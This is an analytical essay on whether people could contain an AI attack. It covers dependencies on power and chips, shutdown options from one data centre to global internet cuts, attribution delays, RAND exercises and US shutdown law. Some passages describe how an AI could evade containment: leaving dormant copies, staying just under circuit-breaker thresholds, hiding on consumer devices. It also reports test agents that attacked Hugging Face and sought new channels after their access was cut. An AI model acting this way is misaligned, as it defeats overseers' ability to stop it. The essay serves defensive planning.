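A slow dependency might therefore prevent an AI from ruling the world for decades, but it wouldn't prevent the AI from doing terrible harm in a weekend. Cutting off electricity could end an attack in seconds, while cutting off the supply of new chips would take years to matter. Sceptics group the two together when they say that an AI needs electricity and chips, but only the need for electricity supports the claim that security forces would contain an attack within minutes or hours. Even then, somebody has to find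 the right switch and be willing to use it.

Engineers can make the loss of some dependencies stop an attacker sooner. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation, or digital permit, from equipment that people control. A robot that could otherwise run for months might then stop within a day, depending on how often it needed a new permit. Manufacturers would have to build this requirement into the hardware before an attack, and it would fail if the AI gained control of the system that issues the permits.

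### Why killing everyone could be self-defeating

The slow dependencies matter most in scenarios where an AI kills everyone. AI Impacts argues that such an AI would destroy its own support, largely because chips are so hard to make without people. A few companies dominate each step of making them, and the steps take place in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on by working with their successors. Even robots with hands as good as a person's would lack these skills, as most people do.

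The most advanced chips also need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML alone has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to the blogger dnhkng's *The Silicon Leash*. If an AI captured a chip factory and killed the people working for those suppliers, the factory's machines would eventually break and no one could make the replacement parts.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could wipe out humanity and survive only if it first had a robot economy. It imagines an AI that secretly takes power in one country and builds robots there, which then build more robots. It guesses that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. To be safe from retaliation, the AI would need hidden data centres and an industry comparable in size to the world economy. Other countries might notice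 something that large and attack it before it was complete.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defined this condition more precisely in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She described a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, it would have to repair and eventually replace its power stations, buildings and chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits on them. Cotra thinks AI systems that killed the last humans before reaching this point would also be destroying themselves.

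RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from a different starting point. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team didn't ask whether an AI would want to exterminate humanity, only whether it could do so using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI would need four things:

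1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people.

The Sociable quotes the last of these as the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers". Vermeer includes it because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had started to collapse. No AI system has this ability today, so the finding is fairly strong evidence against extinction in an early attack.

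Vermeer's study is very weak evidence that an early attack would do limited harm, because his team asked only whether an AI could kill every human being. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people, about eight billion, would not meet that standard, since by his figures the more than 800,000 survivors would be enough for the species to recover. He also expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, though he calls that outcome cataclysmic. Either attack would be the worst disaster in history, and an AI capable of it would not need repair robots.

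### How an AI could get round its need for people

AI Impacts left out of its argument the possibility that the AI might not care what happens to it afterwards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were working on a test that would soon be over. The supply of chips in 2031 would not affect their score, so it gave them no reason to hold back.

An AI that did want to survive could keep people working. The essay on robotic infrastructure accepts that an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while relying on humans for key physical tasks. Human conquerors also usually need the people they conquer. In May 1940, Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing around a thousand people, and threatened to bomb other cities. The Dutch army surrendered the same day, and most Dutch power workers kept supplying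 electricity during the occupation.

AI Impacts replied that an AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, which would be much harder than persuading a small group in one place. How much harder depends on how many people it needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee both thought the number was probably tens of millions today, although Cotra called her figure a guess and nobody has properly counted. She would like researchers to track the number, because once it fell to a few thousand, an AI could manage with only people it had threatened or won over.

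Lee doubts that the number will fall that far soon. Robots might do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person for the rest, and that person has to be where the work is done. If a factory needs material from a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine.

This assumes that the workers know they are helping the AI and could refuse. But most of the people who keep an AI running would do so without being asked. Staff at a power station don't know what each customer's computers are doing, and they would repair the grid after a storm because their own families need it. If the AI had money, it could pay its electricity bill. Its need for people would become a weakness only once those people found out and agreed to stop.

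The AI might also run on hardware that is too common to confiscate. Some participants in online debates imagine that everyone has died and one AI with human-level skills remains, running on a chip powered by a solar panel, with two remotely operated robots. It could collect more chips and panels from empty houses, start another copy of itself on each chip, and use each robot to repair the other. Solar panels last for decades, so it would have a long time to work out how to make chips. This scenario doesn't depend on the grid, which critics say would fail within days or weeks without people. It requires an AI that runs well on a single chip and robots skilled enough to rewire rooftop solar panels.

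An early attacker would probably have neither. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI split across many consumer devices would need excessive computing and respond very slowly. Such devices are therefore better for hiding than for attacking, though smaller and more efficient models would change that.

Finally, an AI could wait until robots can do the work. People who study the question disagree widely about how long that would take.

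### Robots and chips in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Most are fixed in place and repeat a few movements, and they still need people to bring them parts and repair them. The federation's figures are a good measure of factory automation, but an AI that took over every one of these robots still couldn't use them for work outside the factory, such as repairing a transformer.

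Robots with arms and legs could do more of that work, but there are far fewer of them, and estimates of their number differ. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total of just over 22,000 for the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry estimate of more than 40,000 from China alone, or 97 per cent of the world total. Either the two counts use different definitions of a humanoid robot or one of them is badly wrong.

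Many of these robots aren't doing useful work yet. Only about 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the robotics federation's own figure, reported in the Bulgarian site Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Some of those only collect data for training AI models, and carmakers testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten each. The same article says Elon Musk expects Tesla's Optimus to be among the company's hardest products to mass-produce, because almost every part is new and has no supply chain.

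Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mainly the AI that controls them, which companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, because they lack the fine touch of human hands and break down too soon. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is closer to Cotra. He argues that hardware isn't the bottleneck, because people have used remotely controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s.

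Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Suppose factories make 80,000 humanoids this year, twice the Chinese estimate for six months, and double production every year. After about seven years they would have made 10 million, which is the low end of "tens of millions" if each robot replaced one person. That fits Cotra's forecast. But the calculation assumes that every robot still works after seven years and can do a person's job, which Lee doubts.

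Even very capable AI wouldn't produce a robot workforce quickly. Binder modelled an economy in which AI could do all human cognitive work, using US government data on what each industry buys from the others. In the model, robot production took several years to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year, because the machine tools for making robots were scarce. Electricity generation took about four years to double. After this slow first stage, Binder expects a fully automated economy to double its output roughly every year, so an AI's dependence on people could end quite suddenly.

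Chip production is under strain even with human help. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an essay on a personal website, says the most urgent shortage is in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their specialized memory. It says that TSMC, in Taiwan, has a monopoly on this step, and forecasts that the shortage will last until between 2029 and 2031. The three companies that make that memory have sold all they can produce in 2026.

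Raw materials are another weak point. Chipmakers use helium to clean and treat silicon wafers, and a refinery in Qatar used to produce 30 per cent of the world's supply. Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* reports that production there has stopped and that full repairs after an Iranian drone attack will take years. Stockpiles were high, which delays the effect on chip factories.

If thousands of expert engineers backed by governments and investors can't expand chip production quickly, an AI is very unlikely to do it in secret. This is good evidence that no AI system could replace its own supply chain in 2026.

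### When people need the same supplies

Losing power would stop an AI sooner than losing any of its other dependencies, but people need power as much as the AI does. Gruetzemacher lists the five dependencies roughly by how much a shutdown would harm the public, from data centres (least harmful) to power (most harmful). A wide enough power shutdown could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. He also thinks that losing digital networks for days could cause severe shortages, because the companies that deliver goods depend on them.

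Far smaller power cuts kill people. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, more than 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity, many of them for days. State officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. Some of these people would have died even without the power cuts, but the storm shows how deadly a regional blackout can be in bad weather. Deaths caused by a deliberate shutdown would count towards A(T) in the formula for total harm.

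The shared grid therefore gives an AI some protection, because officials would hesitate to black out a region to stop an attack that had so far killed nobody, even if the blackout would certainly work. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food, medicine and backup power for such an emergency, partly because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown that people could survive. He adds that a believable threat of shutdown might also deter an AI from attacking, though only if it cares about surviving.

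Data centres may come to rely less on the public grid. The economist Paul Krugman, in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, writes that the American grid doesn't have enough spare capacity for all the data centres that companies are building, and that there is a lot of talk of making them supply their own power. Their owners could then switch off a data centre's generators without cutting power to nearby homes. But a data centre with its own gas turbines would keep running through a blackout, so responders would have to reach the site or cut off its fuel to stop it.

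## Ways to cut off an AI that has spread

An AI's need for power and computers helps responders only if they can cut them off without doing more harm than the attack would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for an off switch to work: people must identify the dangerous activity in time, it must take place on machines they can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard. These conditions are easiest to meet when the AI runs in one data centre and the owner wants it stopped.

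### Switching off one data centre

The owner's staff would normally start by using management software to end the program, revoke the passwords and keys it uses, and disconnect its servers from the network. This can take just minutes, but the AI may have tampered with that software. If so, staff can still disconnect the servers by pulling out their cables.

To cut power to the whole site, staff have to disconnect the backup supply as well as the main one, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. Otherwise batteries and generators would keep the computers running. Cutting all the power also stops any other important computing at the site, which is a reason to house AI chips separately. If staff know which servers the AI is using, they can unplug only those.

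An emergency switch can cut a data centre's power in seconds, but not every site has one. When an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg burned in March 2021, it had no single cut-off for all its power supplies. According to the local fire service, cutting the power took about three hours, even though the owner was willing and everyone could see which building was on fire.

A company can also withdraw a commercial model from its customers quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5 (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). An Axios headline that Perez cites gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the network defenders for whom it had released Mythos 5. Fable 5 was not available worldwide again until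 1 July.

The episode shows how quickly a company can act on an order it disputes. But the models were not resisting, and Anthropic knew where they were running. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT run across several data centres, so even a willing owner might have to act at many sites.

Finding the hardware is harder if the AI has escaped from its owner. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down an AI confined to data centres as "relatively technically straightforward". But responders would first have to trace the AI, perhaps through its internet addresses, and Barnett and colleagues warn that tracing it could be effectively impossible. They are also unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers.

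Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, he found no instance of anyone stopping the system. When people failed to stop a physical or autonomous system that could have been stopped, they mainly lacked the technical means. Most of the incidents did not resemble attacks, and many involved deepfakes or fraud, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often responders would fail to stop an attack. More autonomous systems were also stopped more often, which slightly favours the sceptics.

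### From one building to the power grid

Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What responders do | How far the disruption reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate or switch off particular systems | One data centre at most |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, restrict networks, disable robots | A region, a country or several countries |
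| 2 | Shut down power or production | Most of society |

Class 0 measures were enough against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face locked them out of its servers, and OpenAI later traced them and shut them down on computers OpenAI controlled. If an AI has copies elsewhere, responders may have to go straight from a local measure to a very large one. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three.

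Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Closing a cloud company's data centres in one region would stop the copies there, but not copies on home computers. Restricting the network could still stop those copies from coordinating, and even a partial restriction would slow them down, though some would probably continue to spread.

Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 measures for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently, because a wide power shutdown would itself be a catastrophe. He would first require very strong evidence and approval from the highest level of government, but admits that strong evidence may be hard to get quickly. A Class 2 shutdown therefore seems unlikely to end an early attack within minutes, even though cutting the power takes effect faster than almost any other measure.

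### Automatic and deliberate responses

Some responses start automatically, without waiting for anyone's approval. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down when measurements leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher calls such responses circuit-breakers and recommends them for accidents.

In one kind of accident, AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. For example, trading programs might drive a price down by responding to each other's sales. This is not an attack, because nobody intends the harm, but responders may not know that at first. Disconnecting the systems from one another stops the reaction, because none of them acts to keep it going. People can then find out what happened and reconnect them.

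An adversary can adapt to a circuit-breaker. If an AI finds out that a hospital's network disconnects after 100 suspicious actions in an hour, it can limit itself to 99 an hour. It could also trigger the disconnection on purpose, so that the disconnection itself disrupts the hospital. A system that reconnects automatically after 15 minutes would let the attacker back in.

For responders facing an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Responders begin with closer monitoring and isolation, and need approval from more senior officials for each harsher measure. They keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. This makes them harder to trick into a disastrous shutdown, but authorisation takes longer, which gives a fast-growing attack more time to spread.

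A sensible compromise is to automate the measures that do little harm if mistaken and leave the rest to people. Software might cut off one suspicious account immediately, while a person decides whether to disconnect the whole hospital. Gruetzemacher makes one exception, for extreme cases in which an AI might stop people from responding at all. Even a very harmful measure could then have an automatic trigger, with a threshold so high that a false alarm is very unlikely. He also wants any circuit-breaker to disconnect the system if someone tampers with the breaker. This protects against sabotage but gives an attacker another way to cause a shutdown.

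### How fast a country can go offline

Governments have shut down national internet connections before, mostly to suppress protests. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, the Egyptian government had five large internet providers cut their connections to the rest of the world, which they did within about 13 minutes of one another. A smaller provider, Noor, stayed online for three more days, and some Egyptians got online by dialing providers abroad over telephone lines. The government restored service on 2 February.

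The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that the Egyptian shutdown cost at least $90 million, or about $18 million a day. That was 3 to 4 per cent of Egypt's daily economic output. The estimate left out losses in industries such as tourism and online retail. The same share of the American economy would be roughly $3 billion a day, and the true cost would probably be higher because American businesses depend more on the internet than Egyptian ones did in 2011.

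Iran's shutdown in November 2019 took about a day to become nearly complete, partly because the country had more separate networks to disconnect. Many domestic services kept working on Iran's internal network. This made the shutdown less harmful to Iranians, but a similar one would let copies of an AI inside the country keep communicating with each other.

A government can cut most of a country's internet links within minutes if a few companies control them and obey. In both countries, officials had legal or practical power over the providers, and most of the people they disconnected had no other way to get online. A government facing an AI with copies in fifty countries would have power over only some of the networks involved.

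### Three last resorts with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, examines three options: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and releasing AI to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

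Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet. The first is for all the largest international providers to withdraw, at once, the messages that networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. Most of the internet would then become unreachable, much as Egypt's networks did. But the US government would need nearly all of those providers to comply at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad. Other networks might automatically reverse the change as a fault. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

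Another approach is to disable the internet's address book, which turns names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. This is more practical, because only twelve organisations run its central servers and nine of them are based in the United States. However, many other computers keep copies of the entries, so Vermeer expects most lookups to keep working for about a day. An AI that had stored the numbers wouldn't need to look anything up, so the shutdown would disrupt people more than the AI.

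Finally, workers could physically disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would carry some of the rest. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every country, and he thinks this couldn't feasibly be done in time to stop a rogue AI.

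All three approaches fail because engineers designed the internet with redundancy, so it keeps working when parts of it go down. A partial shutdown could still slow an AI that needs to move large amounts of data, such as copies of itself. But responders would also have to organise the rest of their work without the internet.

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a pulse of more than 75 per cent of the maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States, an area of about 8 million square kilometres, at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because each one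 changes the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be.

Even then, the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer argues that only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment would fail. The power grid is probably more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy. Losing the grid could stop the AI, but it would also leave people without electricity while they were still fighting. If the AI had protected equipment or backups, the pulse might harm people more than it harmed the AI.

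Other nuclear powers would also have to decide within minutes whether they were under attack. They might mistake American nuclear weapons exploding over their territory for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the United States would need to warn them convincingly beforehand, which removes much of the advantage of being able to act alone. If responders know which data centres to target, cutting their power would be far safer.

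His third option is AI that spreads from computer to computer and either removes the rogue AI or uses up the computing power it needs. Defenders could run this software in their own large data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. Vermeer considers this the most promising of his options, but also highly speculative. To succeed, the software would need advanced hacking skills and enough independence to react to an intelligent opponent. Nobody knows how to give software that much independence and still be sure of controlling it. A kill switch would help people remove the software afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch first.

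A cruder version of this idea went badly in 2003, when someone released Welchia, a program that copied itself between computers, deleted a malicious program called Blaster and tried to install the patch that would keep Blaster out. Welchia spread so aggressively that it overloaded networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. It followed fixed instructions, and Blaster didn't resist removal. Software sent after a rogue AI would face a harder task and could do more damage if it went wrong.

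Vermeer concludes that today's technical tools are unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends more research and planning with other countries before a crisis, and says the lack of good options makes prevention especially important. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about containment, mainly because he assumes governments have prepared for it.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to a narrow set of cases. He assumed an AI that threatened catastrophe and was already likely to spread globally, and he considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He excluded local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres. His paper is therefore good evidence against the idea that people could always turn off the internet if things went wrong, but it is not evidence that responders would fail to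 stop an early attacker running in one or two known buildings.

### When a shutdown is worth the harm

Gruetzemacher suggests that governments should use a class of measures when the attack threatens roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would cause. This works as a rule of thumb if officials are sure that the attack is real and the shutdown will succeed. Usually they won't be. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, q the chance that the measure stops it, B the harm this would prevent and K the harm the measure does. On average, the measure is worthwhile only if

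$$p \times q \times B > K$$

Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a serious attack is under way and a 20 per cent chance that shutting down the internet would stop it. The shutdown is then worthwhile only if the attack threatens at least ten times as much harm as the shutdown would do. If shutting down the American internet for a day cost $3 billion, the attack would have to threaten at least $30 billion of damage, three times the estimated cost of NotPetya. With the same chances, isolating a server that costs $10,000 to replace would be worthwhile if the attack threatened $100,000 of damage, which many ordinary break-ins could do.

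This comparison strongly favours small measures taken early. During an attack, p usually rises as evidence accumulates, but B falls as more of the harm becomes impossible to prevent. If officials wait until they are certain, a shutdown may no longer prevent enough harm to be justified.

K also depends on how responders carry out the shutdown. Perez compares stopping an escalator, which is usually safe, with stopping a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a particular order because an abrupt halt can cause the leak they are trying to prevent. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. If an AI is running part of a power grid or a port, engineers may need to switch to manual control first, which takes longer than shutting the AI off immediately.

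The calculations above measure harm in money, but national shutdowns can also kill people, for instance by cutting off emergency calls. If an attack might kill millions, even a small chance of stopping it could justify a very harmful measure. But officials might reason similarly in every frightening false alarm, and several unnecessary shutdowns could do more harm than one real attack.

### Why an attack may resume

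If a copy of the AI survives containment, the attack may start again once responders reconnect the network. Gruetzemacher thinks an adversarial AI would probably leave inactive copies behind for this purpose, and might return with useful knowledge of how the first attempt failed.

The problem can recur without such planning. After OpenAI replaced its software store, its test agents found a new way to communicate, because the company had removed their access without fixing what made them seek it.

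Removing every copy is difficult because defenders have to succeed on every machine. Suppose an AI has copied itself to 1,000 computers, and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of cleaning each one, independently of the others. On average, ten copies survive, and the chance of removing them all is about 1 in 23,000. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, defenders would need a 99.99 per cent chance of cleaning each computer.

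A surviving copy of the AI isn't always dangerous. The machine holding it may be too weak to run it, and engineers who know about the attack can fix the flaws that let it spread. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and checking them before they regain full access. Even a temporary stop would be valuable, because defenders would be better prepared for a second attack.

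Containment measures do harm for as long as they stay in place. A hospital can manage for months without one server, but it cannot go that long without electricity. At $3 billion a day, 30 days without the internet would cost the United States $90 billion, so officials would be under great pressure to reconnect before engineers had finished checking for the AI.

The surest remedy is to replace all the computers and network equipment the AI might have reached. Gruetzemacher doubts a government would do this unless the attack had come close to destroying society. Companies sometimes do something similar on a smaller scale; Maersk reinstalled its computers after the NotPetya cyberattack. But a country has many millions of computers and phones, most of them in private homes.

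## Recognising an attack and authorising a response

Responders can't disconnect a server, let alone a country, until someone has decided that an attack is under way and authorised them to act. In the electricity company example, recognising the attack and authorising a response took 64 of the 120 minutes.

People who have recognised an attack may still not know who is responsible. Identifying the attacker, called attribution, isn't one of the five parts of containment time because responders can often contain an attack without it. For example, a technician can disconnect hacked water pumps without knowing who broke into them. But if the right response depends on who the attacker is, officials may not authorise a response until they know.

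The hijackings of 11 September 2001 show how late permission can come. The times below are from the 9/11 Commission, and some are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:14 | Hijackers take over the first airliner |
| 8:25 | Air traffic controllers realise it is a hijacking |
| 8:38 | Controllers tell the military |
| 8:46 | The airliner hits the World Trade Center |
| 10:03 | The fourth and last airliner crashes in Pennsylvania |
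| 10:10–10:15 | The vice president authorises fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the regional air defence headquarters |

On 11 September 2001, the United States had the strongest air force in the world, but permission to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the air defence headquarters 28 minutes after the last crash. The headquarters did not pass the order on to its pilots because commanders were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Earlier permission might not have helped much, since the military heard about the other three hijackings too late to intercept the planes. Passengers stopped the fourth airliner from reaching its target. They had learned about the other attacks by telephone and didn't need anyone's approval to fight back.

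Authorisation can also be quick. On 13 December 2020, the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks. That night the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the US government's civilian networks, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the program and report back by noon the next day. CISA already had the legal power to do this and didn't need to know who the hackers were. But the malicious updates had been going out since March, so it had taken about nine months to recognise the attack.

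### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has tested how senior officials might make these decisions in an AI attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of its Robot Insurgency exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run took two hours and used different players, who needed no preparation. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

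In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. The players had to advise the president even though nobody could tell them who was responsible.

The second turn was set one week later. Investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

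The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from exploiting the confusion elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

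A government can't easily do all of this at once. Moving forces towards the Taiwan Strait would make it very hard to ask Chinese officials for access to their networks on the same day. Asking would also be a serious mistake if China were the attacker.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that confronting China prevents 100 units of harm if China launched the attack and causes 200 if it didn't. Confronting it is worthwhile only if officials are more than two-thirds sure, because at two-thirds the expected gain and loss are both about 67 units. In the first hours of a crisis, officials might have three suspects and be no more than 50% sure of any one.

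The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Officials can use these measures to start containing an attack before they know who is behind it, and most resemble the small, early steps that do little harm if officials are wrong. But players who feared another attack within days also leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

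### What the players found missing

In every run, the players wanted to shut down only the machines that were most at risk, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or what else would fail if they switched them off, so they fell back on the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own most of the machines, and foreign companies made many of them, so officials would need to arrange cooperation with both before a crisis.

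They also wanted people who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, trace its owner, and judge whether an attack was deliberate or an accident. Many pointed out that most people with these skills work for AI companies. In one run, players realised that the rogue agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate the response. Other requests included backups for finance, food and health care, ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis, and a private line to Beijing that both governments had already practised using.

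Two of the groups discussed what the public should do. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared crowds would smash equipment the responders needed. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed the government needed a message ready.

Players in all four runs raised the need for attribution, targeted shutdowns and cooperation with China, which suggests that these concerns were not limited to one group. But the players were less senior than their roles. By RAND's count, current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and researchers filled the other 33. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

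The exercises don't measure how long a real response would take. The designers chose the one-week gap, so players could not shorten it with better investigators or lengthen it by arguing. Nobody had to carry out an order either, for example by finding a cloud company's night manager and persuading him that the caller really was from the government. The agents' worldwide spread in the second turn is not evidence that containment would fail, because the designers had written that turn in advance and the agents spread whatever the players had recommended in the first.

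RAND plans further runs in which players may have fast attribution or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster attribution changes players' decisions, but not how quickly investigators can attribute an attack.

### How long attribution takes

Real cyberattacks give some idea. The table shows how long governments took to blame someone publicly for five well-known attacks.

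| Attack | Became known | Public attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | US blames North Korea, December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | US blames North Korea, December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | UK and US blame Russia, February 2018 | 7½ months |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | US blames Russian intelligence, April 2021 | 4 months |
| Viasat satellite network | February 2022 | US, UK and EU blame Russia, May 2022 | 2½ months |

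Governments often know who was responsible before they say so, because they want to agree on a statement with allies or protect their sources. These delays are therefore upper limits on how long investigators needed. American agencies had called the SolarWinds attack "likely Russian in origin" after about three weeks. A week would still be fast by comparison, and OpenAI took about that long after the last action at Hugging Face to trace the attack to its own agents.

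Early guesses about who is behind an attack can also be badly wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into computers at several American military bases. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Attackers sometimes plant false clues. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their program look North Korean, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

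AI makes some of the usual clues to an attacker's identity less useful. Investigators look at the hours a hacker works, the language of their notes and the tools they have used before. AI agents can work around the clock in any language, and thousands of unconnected customers may be using the same model. Motive is also a poor guide if no human ordered the attack.

However, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers may have a record of everything the attacker asked and the agent did, which is better evidence than human hackers usually leave. But investigators need to know which company to ask. In a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”*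 (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, attributes these details to CrowdStrike. Anthropic's records alone would probably have shown only the request for help selling the data.

### Who can order a shutdown

No US federal law yet specifically authorises officials to shut down a dangerous AI model, so they would have to use laws written for other purposes.

The broadest power over networks comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers the modern internet, and a data centre may not count as a communication facility. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, which could cut off a foreign attacker's rented servers. The threat must come at least largely from abroad,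 so the act would be poorly suited to a rogue AI from California. Judges can give the FBI warrants to enter infected computers. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology but not whether it may run.

Powers over electricity are limited. Once the president has identified an emergency that threatens the grid, the energy secretary can order measures, but only to protect the grid's reliability. A 2025 Texas law lets grid operators cut off new large data centres when electricity runs short. A similar arrangement could help against a rogue AI if someone also disconnected the data centre's backup supply.

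Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that large AI companies would have to keep the ability to block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down completely. The homeland security secretary could order a company to take one of these steps, though the government could not take them itself. The order would have to be in proportion to the danger and follow consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

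The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers models that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. An attack that takes 58 hours would be over long before that deadline, though the reports may still be useful for learning lessons.

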